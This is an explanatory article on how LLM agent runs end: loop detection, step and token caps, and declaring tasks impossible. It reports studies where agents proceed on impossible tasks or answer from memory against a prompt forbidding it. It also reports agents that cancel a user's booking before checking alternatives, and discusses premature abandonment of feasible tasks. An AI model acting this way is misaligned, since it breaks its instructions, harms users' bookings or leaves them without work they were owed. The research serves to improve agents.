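# How LLM agents stop: detecting impossible tasks, resetting after failure, and what each choice costs

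## How an agent run starts, continues and ends

An LLM agent is a computer program that gives a task to a large language model (LLM), carries out the actions specified in the model's output, adds the results to the model's input, and repeats this until something stops the process. People use agents to find and fix bugs, book travel and manage files. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads at each point (the context), executes the actions and enforces any limits the developer has set. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first model call to termination, and the record of a run is called its trajectory.

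Ending a run at the right moment is harder than starting one because the loop doesn't check whether the task is possible. An agent may keep working on an impossible task until its budget runs out, or quit a difficult but possible one when two more steps would have finished it.

### One pass through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends only when the model returns a message for the user, whatever the state of the task.

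Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on its programming agent, Claude Code. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first pass, the model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth, it writes a short report without calling a tool, which ends the run. If the developer had capped the run at two passes, it would have ended before the edit.

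Anthropic calls each of these passes a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls, so a limit of "20 turns" can mean different things in different products. "Step" is a less ambiguous word for a single pass.

As a run continues, both the context and the environment state accumulate. The context holds every earlier action and its output, including the failed ones. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of text sent to the model grows with the square of the run's length, though caching keeps the amount of computation closer to linear. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in the run. The environment state is everything the agent has changed outside its context, such as edited files,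 sent emails and cancelled reservations. An agent that starts again after a failure has to decide what to do about both.

### The ways a run can end

An early definition of a finished run comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) counted a run as finished when the agent concluded that it was done and returned an answer, or when some condition showed that it would not complete the task, such as being stuck in a repetitive loop. Current harnesses make finer distinctions between the ways a run can end.

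The ordinary ending is a claim of success. It is only a claim: the model has written that the tests pass or that the flight is booked, and unless somebody has added a check, nothing in the loop compares the sentence with the world. An agent can also declare the task impossible, or put a question to the user. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) accordingly lists two reasons for which Claude ends an ordinary run, that it judges the task complete or that it needs more context. For the harness these endings look alike, since each is a message without a tool call. Somebody has to read the message to find out which one occurred. (A refusal, where the model declines the request on grounds of policy, is a separate matter, and Anthropic's software marks it with its own code.)

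The harness can also stop a run when it reaches a cap on steps or spending. Anthropic has two more endings, one for runs that use up their retries at producing output in a required format and one for errors during execution. A user can also interrupt the program, or a failure monitor can intervene from outside the loop. A failure monitor is a separate program or model that watches the run and predicts whether it will fail.

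Both companies now offer an outer loop around this one. In Claude Code, the user sets a goal, and each time the agent stops, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges the goal "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" (Anthropic, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*). If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent goes back to work. Codex has a similar command, which keeps the agent looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget, according to Willison (2026), *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.

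luna-shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, a programmer's reading of the Codex source code, finds separate labels for goals that are complete, blocked, paused, or out of budget. The example there is an agent told to bring the response time of a checkout page below 120 milliseconds. It gets from 180 down to 130 and the budget runs out. The goal is then "budget-limited", which is the honest label, because a cap is silent on whether the last ten milliseconds were within reach. The software company Qoder draws the practical consequence in its developer documentation: after a run hits its cap, look for loops or blocked tools before raising the limit.

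### Two ways to be wrong

A task is infeasible if no sequence of available actions can complete it from the starting state. There are four possible cases, since a task is either feasible or infeasible and the agent either stops or continues.

| | The agent stops | The agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible task | Error if the run would have succeeded: **false abort** | Correct, as long as this run can still succeed |
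| Infeasible task | Correct, and cheaper the sooner it happens | Error: **false continue** |

Even when a task is feasible, as in the top row, a particular run may not be worth finishing, because the agent may already have made success unlikely or impossible. A false continue therefore means continuing a run that cannot or will not succeed, whatever the reason, and a false abort means stopping a run that would have succeeded. A false abort is called premature abandonment when the agent itself stops the run, by quitting or by declaring a feasible task impossible.

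A false abort is harder to detect than a false continue, which shows up as extra spending. The trajectory of a false abort looks like a sensible decision, and the only way to expose the error is to let the run go on or to give the same task to another agent and watch it succeed.

Testing for only one error is misleading, since an agent that never stops commits no false aborts and an agent that always stops commits no false continues. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building tasks in pairs. The two tasks share a simulated environment and differ in one detail, such as a removed tool or a contradictory record, so that acting is right in one and wrong in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always declining scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts at random with probability *p* gets a pair right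 with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. Some of the benchmark's tasks are ambiguous or dangerous rather than infeasible, but the same pairing method works for testing infeasibility.

### Infeasible, dead-ended or too hard

From inside a run, three quite different situations can produce the same string of error messages.

In automated planning, a dead end is a state that can be reached from the start but from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001, *The FF Planning System*). In Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, pushing a box into an unmarked corner creates a dead end because the box can never be moved out. Search programs do not always detect dead ends. In one case from *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), a search explored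 over 300 more positions past a dead end before running out of budget.

On the planners' definition, an infeasible task is one whose starting state is already a dead end. For agents, it is useful to reserve "dead end" for a state reached during a run on a feasible task, because returning to the start gets an agent out of any dead end but can't make an infeasible task feasible. A construction by Hoffmann and Nebel shows this by adding to any planning task an action that restores the initial state from every state. If the original task was solvable, the new one has no dead ends, because the agent can always go back to the beginning and follow a working plan. If the original was unsolvable, it remains so.

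The remaining tasks are possible but beyond this particular agent. Some sequence of available actions would work, but the agent does not find it or cannot carry it out reliably. Returning to the start may help a little if the agent's behaviour varies between attempts. More often, a different method, a stronger model or a person is needed. Reporting such a task as impossible would be false, and harmful if the user then drops it.

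### Five responses to a failure

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. The agent has held a seat and reserved a room, and now it has to pay. Either the payment tool times out or the agent doesn't have one.

The agent can *retry the action* by sending the same payment request again. This is the natural choice after a timeout, provided the agent first checks whether the original charge went through, but it doesn't help when a tool is missing.

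*Repair* changes only the damaged part of the plan. The agent keeps the seat and the room and looks for another way to pay, perhaps by settling the fare at the airport. If it finds one, the agent can finish the run without a payment tool, which means the task was feasible.

*Replanning* means making a new plan from the current state. If the agent has a seat on hold and a room reserved, it might plan a train journey that the user's rail pass covers and release the seat as part of the new plan.

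In a *reset*, the agent returns to an earlier or initial state. It cancels the room, releases the seat, clears its history and begins again from the request. Harnesses can also clear the history without undoing the bookings, or undo the bookings without clearing the history. A reset makes sense if the agent's earlier choices block the task, for example if it reserved a room on dates that no flight fits. It does not help if the agent lacks a tool it needs. The environment must also allow a reset. A test sandbox can return to its first state, but an airline generally will not reverse the sale of a non-refundable ticket.

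Last, the agent can *abandon* the task by stopping and telling the user what is missing. This is the correct ending when the agent has no payment tool and no workaround.

The timing of that last response matters as much as the choice. An agent can see from the tool list that a tool is missing before it acts, but it can discover that a tool fails only by using it. Of the 263 pairs that Liu and colleagues built, 166 have an obstacle that an agent could detect in advance and 97 have one that emerges during the run. In their travel example, a user wants to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat existed, and reported this accurately to a user who now had no flight. An agent that checked availability first would have given the same report without cancelling the user's booking.

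Harness designers distinguish errors that need the user's attention from temporary ones. Anthropic's goal command clears the goal and stops after an error such as an exhausted credit balance, but leaves the goal active after a rate limit or an overloaded server. These errors are easy to sort because the error message includes the cause. "No results found" is harder for an agent to interpret, because the cause could be an empty database, a misspelt query or a broken search tool.

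### Why no general test settles the matter

For a simple, idealised class of tasks, there are procedures that determine whether a given task is possible, but they can be far too slow to be practical.

The standard idealisation is propositional STRIPS planning. A state is a list of facts, such as "seat held", "room reserved" and "fare paid", each of which is true or false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The question is whether any sequence of actions leads from the initial state to one where the goal facts hold. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that this question is PSPACE-complete. This means that it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved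 this way. Computer scientists expect that no method solves all such problems in polynomial time, though Bylander noted that this was unproved.

The memory bound comes from a method that checks whether a plan exists without writing it down. With *n* facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may be nearly that long, so storing it would take too much memory. To decide whether a plan of length *N* connects two states, the method tries every possible state as a halfway point and checks each half the same way, with length *N*/2. The nesting is only about log₂ *N* levels deep. For 30 facts there are about a billion states, but the method needs to store only a few of them for each of 30 levels. It can be very slow, because it may have to try a billion halfway points at every level.

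Bylander's result holds even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely and that actions always have their intended effects. Hoffmann and Nebel used the return-to-start action described above to prove that deciding whether a task contains dead ends is also PSPACE-complete. If the number of objects is unlimited, deciding whether a plan exists can become undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers correctly in every case. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) sets out which conditions make planning decidable or undecidable.

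These are worst cases. Brafman and Domshlak point out in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* that practical planners solve large problems in many domains. Some planners can also prove that a problem has no solution. According to *The Fast Downward Planning System*, Fast Downward reports a problem as unsolvable once it has verified that every state on the edge of its search is a dead end. The more serious obstacle for an LLM agent is that it lacks the information needed for such a check. Fast Downward starts from a complete description of the actions and their effects, but an agent on a travel website has only a few tool descriptions and whatever the pages have shown so far, so it cannot list every state it could reach.

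An agent has to decide when to stop without knowing whether the task is feasible. Suppose a task has an 80% chance of being feasible, and each attempt at a feasible task has a 30% chance of success. The probability that the task is feasible falls to about 40% after five failures and about 10% after ten. If success is worth $20 and an attempt costs $1, another attempt is worthwhile while its chance of success exceeds 5%, which is true until the ninth failure. An agent that follows this rule spends $9 on every infeasible task and abandons about 4% of feasible ones. Raising the threshold would reduce spending on infeasible tasks but cause the agent to abandon more feasible ones, and no threshold avoids both losses.

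The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, which is its weakest point. Hoffmann and Nebel tried restarting their planner's fast search with random variations whenever it failed, but found no task on which a restart did significantly better than the previous attempt, because all the attempts ran into the same problems. They had the planner switch to a slower, exhaustive search instead. If an agent's attempts are that similar, its tenth failure adds little to what the first showed about the task, and there is a stronger case for changing the method than for declaring the task impossible.

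## Endless loops, step caps and repetition detectors

A rule such as "give up after nine failures" requires a failure counter, which the basic agent loop doesn't have. The agent runs for as long as it keeps requesting tools, even if it requests the same one every time.

### How loops arise

In the simplest kind of loop, the agent repeats a call and gets the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. The agent ran the same search three times without marking the server it found, so each search returned the same one.

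An agent can also go back and forth between two states without getting closer to its goal. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, describe an agent in a simulated household that had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled. Then it examined the closed microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed it and examined it again.

A loop can also involve several agents. For example, one agent writes a draft, another asks for changes, the first sends a new draft, and neither has the job of ending the exchange.

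Sometimes the fault is in the harness. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sample assistant from NVIDIA calls the model inside an endless loop. If the reply is empty, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again. It has no limit on attempts, so it stops only if the model produces a usable reply.

### Loops built into the harness

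Hou and colleagues call this an infinite agentic loop, meaning a path in the program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. Ordinary code checkers miss many of these loops because the source code may not contain a visible one. A developer registers a tool or connects two workflow steps, and the agent framework (a library of ready-made parts for building agents) runs the loop.

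The scanner IAL-Scan reads a project's source code without running it. It extracts facts such as model calls, retry rules, exits and limits, and translates each framework's conventions into a common form. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the points that control repetition, the costly calls, the places where the history or other stored data grows, and the functions or workflows that contain them. The edges show which nodes can lead to others through ordinary calls, workflow transitions, tool use or retries. Finally, the scanner looks for groups of nodes that can all reach one another, which means the program can cycle among them, and checks whether each cycle has a limit.

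A limit on turns, retries or time is an effective bound if it applies to the repeated path itself. An exit that depends on the model's output is not an effective bound, since the model may never produce that output. A limit can also be in the wrong place. If an evaluator keeps returning work to an agent limited to ten turns per call, every call ends, but the evaluator can keep making new ones. A developer who writes the workflow as a state machine can avoid this by putting a counter on each cycle.

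The scanner found 340 candidate cycles in 6,549 Python projects. An LLM filter reduced these to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects.

| What repeats without an effective bound | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflow cycles | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
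| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 |

That is under 1% of the projects. The scanner counts a framework's default cap as a bound, which probably helps explain the low figure. It also misses some loops. The researchers found seven more when they checked alerts from two LLM-based alternatives. A confirmed case means the code could run without limit, though some of these programs may never have done so in use. The scan also leaves out agents that make no progress inside a properly capped loop, because that can't be detected from the source code. Those runs end, but they can be expensive by then.

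### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

Suppose an agent's instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 500 tokens to the history. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 2,500 and the third 3,000. Over *n* steps the total is 2,000*n* + 500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten steps send 42,500 tokens and a hundred steps send 2,675,000, so ten times as many steps require about 63 times as much input.

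Prompt caching reduces the bill, because providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price for text the model has already processed. At that rate, the ten-step run costs the same as 10,100 uncached tokens and the hundred-step run the same as 313,850, which is still 31 times as much. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, simulated caching on 600 published trajectories of programming agents and found that 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Cost estimates that ignored caching were about seven times too high. The number of steps accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of a tool's output for 4%. Steps and cost are partly related by definition, because every step is another model call, but the result means a loop of tiny, useless calls can still be expensive.

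*Agentic Context Management* (2026) shows that a harness can make the total number of tokens sent grow linearly by keeping the context at a fixed size *W*, so that *n* steps send *nW* tokens. Harnesses usually do this by summarising older steps, but summaries also make agents loop more.

### Detecting a repeated step

DeLoop counts a step as a repeat if its tool call and its observation, the text the tool returned, both match those of a single earlier step. It normalises the calls before comparing them, so differences in spacing and argument order don't matter. The observations must be identical, so a repeated call with a new result doesn't count. DeLoop classifies a run as looping if it contains at least one repeat.

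Chen and colleagues applied this test to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming puzzles into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. With the full history in context, 29.0% of runs looped. The share rose to 57.3% when the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

To test whether missing records caused the repeated calls, the researchers sampled the agent's next action at 300 points after a summary, with and without the record of its latest call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Missing records explain only part of the repetition, however, because in 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

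Across six models, 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them. The loops may not have caused all those failures, since harder tasks tend to take longer and give an agent more chances to repeat itself.

When a harness detects a repeated call, it can refuse the call, warn the agent or end the run. Chen and colleagues tried all three. Refusing duplicates saved nothing, because the agent kept proposing them (in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without refusals) and the model still had to generate each proposal. With warnings, the loop rate was still 58.7%. Ending the run when a detector fired saved 13% of steps but lowered success from 25.1% to 21.7%. Some of the stopped runs would probably have recovered, though the difference in success is only about ten tasks.

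Reminders worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs DNA-sequencing pipelines. Its model often repeated a tool call when it should have finished. An agent that only needs to wrap up is easier to redirect than one that doesn't know what to try next. A prompt that forced the model to write a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two ran until they reached the cap on calls.

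Training had a much larger effect on looping. DeLoop pairs each repeated action with the first later action in the same run that breaks the loop, then uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the loop-breaking action. This requires no information about which runs succeeded. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs and its steps per task fell from 15.0 to 4.7, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%.

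Part of the saving came from finishing sooner. At 250 points where the agent had looped, the untrained model submitted a final answer 3.6% of the time and the trained model 24.0%. The earlier answers don't seem to have lowered its success rate, since both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs on the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average. Larger models did gain from the training, with Qwen3-32B's success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%.

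### Why LoopRoute counts state and action together

DeLoop's test needs the tool's response, so it can identify a repeat only after the call. LoopRoute, the method of Yu and colleagues, checks the action before the call, using the current state instead of the response. A repeated action in the same state is a better sign that the agent is stuck than a repeated action or a repeated state alone. An agent can go north in five different rooms, or return to the same hallway to try a different door each time, without being stuck.

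LoopRoute labels the current state using observed facts, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. It leaves out the step number and the history because these change even when the agent is in a loop. If the agent has already taken the proposed action twice in that state, LoopRoute blocks the third attempt and calls for help.

The default agent here is Jev, a fast and cheap model that picks from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. After a block, an LLM takes over for two actions and then returns control to Jev. In the microwave example, the LLM opened the door and took out the tomato, and Jev completed the task at step 34. Without help, Jev had run to the 100-step limit.

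Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute with seven LLMs on household tasks (ALFWorld), navigation and retrieval (MapReader) and a cooking game (TextWorld). The table gives success rates, which are averages over the seven LLMs for setups that used an LLM. In the "next-best action" control, Jev replaces a blocked action with its next choice, without help from an LLM.

| | ALFWorld | MapReader | TextWorld cooking |
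|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, next-best action after a block | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with LoopRoute | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| LLM throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| Average cost saving, LoopRoute against LLM throughout | 71% | 31% | 46% |

On MapReader, the control cut actions beyond the repeat threshold from 5,462 to 42, well below the 282 that remained with LoopRoute and one of the LLMs, but it solved only 62% of tasks. An agent that doesn't know how to proceed can waste its steps on different actions just as easily. When the LLM helps also seems to matter. Yu and colleagues tested a version in which an LLM stepped in at random for about as many actions as LoopRoute did, and success on MapReader was 74%, compared with 99% for LoopRoute in the same test. But the random version took over for one action at a time, so timing may not explain the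 whole gap.

LoopRoute does worst on cooking, where a mistake can be permanent. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it controlled every action, but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. An agent can reach a dead end like this without repeating itself, so a repetition detector can miss it.

### What exact matching misses and wrongly flags

An agent might search for "cheap flights Oslo", then "Oslo cheap flights", then "low-cost flights to Oslo", and get the same results each time. A detector that looks for identical calls misses this loop because the wording changes. A detector that looks for identical outputs would also miss a repeat if the tool's output included a timestamp.

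Looser matching would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag a lot of useful work. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments that either returned identical text or differed only by a small edit. They appeared in 77.9% of tasks with summaries. In runs with the full history, they were more common in solved tasks than in failed ones, probably because agents often test similar inputs to see what changes.

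Exact matching also flags useful repeats. An agent waiting for a long job to finish may check its status every minute and get the reply "running" each time. By DeLoop's definition, every check after the first is a repeat, even though the agent is right to wait. A harness can exempt status checks or require more repeats before it acts. The detector in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, flags an agent when the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. This rule tolerates short waits, but it still flags long ones and doesn't catch an agent that alternates between two calls.

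When Jev ran without help, it took the same action in the same state at least three times in 159 tasks, and it went on to solve 24 of them. Ending each run at the third repeat would have prevented 135 false continues but caused 24 false aborts. Recovery was much more common on ALFWorld, where Jev solved 14 of 44 such tasks, than on MapReader, where it solved 3 of 64.

### Caps on steps, tokens, money and time

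Since no detector catches every loop, harnesses also set hard caps. A cap guarantees that the run ends, as long as the harness enforces it over the whole loop. A step cap is simple, but it is a poor guide to cost because later steps cost more than earlier ones. A cap on tokens or money limits the bill, provided the harness estimates the size of the next call before making it. Neither kind of cap stops a command that never returns, so the harness also needs a time limit.

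A token cap can also end runs for reasons unrelated to progress. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested an agent with a longer prompt describing a scientific profession. The harness resent the prompt at every step, which used up the token budget faster. The agent reached a token or time limit in 88 of 180 runs, compared with 61 of 180 without the extra text, and its success rate fell from 56.7% to 46.7%. Agents that finished within budget did about equally well with and without the prompt, though this was compared in only one round of runs.

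The larger problem is that a cap stops agents that are progressing slowly as well as agents that are stuck. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of programming agents, a 60-step cap cut off 112 runs. When rerun with a 120-step cap, 108 of them succeeded. The original cap had also distorted the study's comparison, because agents with vaguer instructions needed more steps and so hit the cap more often.

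*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured how token caps affect token use and success on 136 small Python repair tasks. The main cap allowed 1,532 tokens, about twice what a typical first attempt uses. It reduced average use from about 10,100 tokens per run to 630, but success also fell, from 73.5% to 53.5%. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they hit a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these accounted for most of the tokens used. Most of the saving came from ending those runs early, but the cap also stopped many runs that needed only a few more attempts. The trade-off might differ for larger tasks and stronger models.

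Telling the agent about the cap didn't help. Success was 57.9% when the prompt stated the budget and 60.7% when it contained an unrelated sentence of the same length. With neither sentence, success was 53.5%, so without the unrelated sentence as a control, the budget notice would have appeared to help. To spare slow but promising runs, a harness needs evidence about the run itself, which learned predictors of failure are meant to use.

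### Runs that continue after the task is solved

Some wasted steps come after the agent has already succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied programming agents that fix reported bugs in real software projects. A program between the agent and the model saved the current fix, called a patch, after every step. After the run, the researchers tested each distinct patch with the benchmark's official tests. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement didn't affect its behaviour.

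Termination lag is the number of steps between the first patch that passes the tests and the end of the run. The table gives medians for runs that ended with a correct patch. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in Python, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 in nine languages.

| Model | SWE-bench version | Steps after first correct patch | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 16 | 35% |
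| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Verified | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 6 | 36% |

These steps also process more tokens than average, because the context is already long and keeps growing. For Laguna-XS.2 on the Python tasks, the context grew by 78% after the first correct patch.

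Agents spent 48–63% of the extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15–29% on reading files and searching the code. A repetition detector would catch little of this if each test or search is new. Some of the checking is also necessary, because the agent can't see the official tests and its first edit is often wrong. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, even among runs of Seed-OSS, another open model, that eventually produced a correct patch, only 38% had a first edit that passed. The lag is therefore an upper limit on what a better stopping rule could save.

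Continuing also carries a risk, since between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and ended with a wrong one. A step cap could prevent some of these losses if the harness submits whatever patch exists when the cap is reached, as the programming agent SWE-agent does when a run exceeds its budget. But the cap would have to come at the right time. Qwen3-Coder's successful runs on the Python tasks reached their first correct patch at a median of step 30 and ended at a median of step 48. A cap at step 30 would remove most of the steps taken after the first correct patch, but it would also stop about half of those runs before they had a correct patch to submit.

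## Declaring a task impossible

A step cap ends a run without showing whether the task was possible. An agent can end the run more usefully by declaring the task impossible and naming the obstacle. It can make the declaration by calling a dedicated tool or replying with an agreed word such as "STOP". The harness can then distinguish this ending from a claim of success, and the user learns what would have to change.

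An agent can declare a task impossible before it starts work, if the request or the tool list shows the obstacle, or later, when it runs into the obstacle. Either way, it is judging the task as the user set it. If the agent's own actions have blocked its progress, it has reached a dead end, and a new attempt might still succeed.

### What justifies the verdict

Repeated failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible. A better reason to declare it impossible is that every way of doing it needs something the agent doesn't have, such as a payment tool or a photo that the user wrongly believes is on the desktop. The instructions can also contradict each other, as when one test requires a function to return 4 for some input and another requires 5 for the same input.

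Whether a task is possible also depends on which actions are allowed. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, where an agent with a terminal and internet access can get around many obstacles by writing a script or installing an extension. The researchers' prompt classifies a task as infeasible if only such a workaround would complete it, because the user asked for a feature of a particular application. A user who would accept a script would call the same task possible, so a benchmark needs fixed rules about allowed actions before anyone can label its tasks.

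### Removing the tools a task needs

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn solvable tasks into impossible ones with an automatic method called FeasiGen. They have several agents do the same task, list the tools used in each successful run, and remove every tool that appears on all the lists. The agent under test gets the remaining tools.

Suppose three agents book a flight. All three use the search, booking and payment tools, and one also checks the user's calendar. FeasiGen removes the search, booking and payment tools but leaves the calendar tool, since two agents succeeded without it.

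GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the successful runs. The method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four tool-use benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models. They instructed each model to check the task against its tools before starting and to reply "STOP" with a reason if a required tool was missing. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the model went ahead. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for five of the models.

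| Model | Success on original tasks | False continue rate | Tokens if it stopped | Tokens if it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest false continue rate of the nine models, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest. An agent that isn't explicitly told to look for missing tools would probably do worse.

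Models that were good at completing tasks weren't always good at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate but went ahead on more than half of the infeasible tasks. The two models that went ahead on infeasible tasks least often also had the lowest success rates. They may have stopped on some solvable tasks too, but the published success rates don't separate those stops from other failures.

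Models used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens when they went ahead as when they stopped. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since a model stopped on one set of tasks and continued on another. But these runs lasted ten turns or fewer, and an agent that misses the obstacle in a longer task could waste far more tokens.

Models went ahead with infeasible tasks most often on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 99.1% of the infeasible tasks there. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer chains of dependent tool calls make a missing tool harder to notice.

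Letting the model reason before it answered cut the false continue rate by 14.6 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest, which tended to suggest outside services the user could try instead of stopping. Model size also had mixed effects. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter version went ahead more often than the 70-billion-parameter one because it tended to offer partial answers and alternatives rather than firmly refuse.

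### Tasks that were possible after all

FeasiGen assumes that if several successful agents all used a tool, the task can't be done without it. Two annotators checked 283 of the tasks and found that 15, about 5%, were still solvable or at least not clearly infeasible. In eight cases, another tool could do the same job. For example, the method had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two, the user's request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators recorded no clear reason for the other five.

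If that sample is representative, even a perfect agent would have a false continue rate of about 5%. This makes little difference to a score of 23.5%, but it matters for the much lower scores of some model pairs.

Models also completed some of the supposedly impossible tasks. It isn't clear how many, because the published counts of correct completions are the same as the counts of all false continues. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. In some cases the model may simply not have needed the tool, since a language model can define a word without a dictionary. The prompt told models not to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge, so such answers broke the rules, but they might have satisfied a real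 user.

### Checking before starting

One way to catch impossible tasks is to make the check a separate job. Cheng and colleagues tested pairs of models in which a planner worked out the steps and the tools needed, and an executor carried out the plan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false continue rate was 54.6% when it worked alone and 17.5% as the executor for a GPT-5.5 planner.

That comparison exaggerates the value of planning, because GPT-5.5 alone scored 23.5%. Much of the improvement could come from giving the decision to a model that judges feasibility better. Models that improved when they became planners provide stronger evidence. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead on 57.8% of infeasible tasks alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. The executor gave the pair a second chance to stop, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the pair would still have gone ahead on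 about 14% if the two models had missed obstacles independently at their usual rates. A planner has to list the required tools before either model calls one, which probably makes a missing tool easier to notice.

But the pairs ran only on infeasible tasks, so how often they would have refused solvable ones is unknown. The 2.6% is below the roughly 5% a perfect agent would get, which suggests that this pair refused some tasks it could have done.

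Kumar and colleagues tested a checker on both kinds of task. The checker is a feasibility gate that runs before the agent's planner and executor, and all three use the model qwen3.7-plus. The gate can make up to 20 model calls to investigate the task. It can list and read files, check which software is installed, and search the web for documentation. It then either refuses the task or passes its findings to the planner.

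Of the 361 OSWorld tasks tested, 27 were infeasible. The gate refused 20 of these and none of the 334 feasible tasks. With so few infeasible tasks, its detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 87%. The evidence that it rarely refuses feasible tasks is stronger, at least on this benchmark. But the gate's prompt describes in detail what OSWorld counts as infeasible, so it might be less accurate for users with different views on which workarounds are acceptable. When the gate ran out of calls before reaching a verdict, which happened 14 times, it treated the task as feasible. This default avoids false refusals but lets some infeasible tasks through.

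A correct refusal cost $0.007 on average. When the gate missed an infeasible task, the agent spent an average of 31 steps and $0.369 on it. But the gate also runs on every feasible task, which adds to its cost. If the 20 refused tasks would otherwise have cost as much as the missed ones, the refusals saved about $7.20, or roughly two cents for each feasible task. In one run for which Kumar and colleagues published a breakdown, the gate used all 20 of its calls and cost about five cents. Most checks probably cost less, and the gate's findings also help the planner, but the savings from refusals alone may not cover the cost of the gate.

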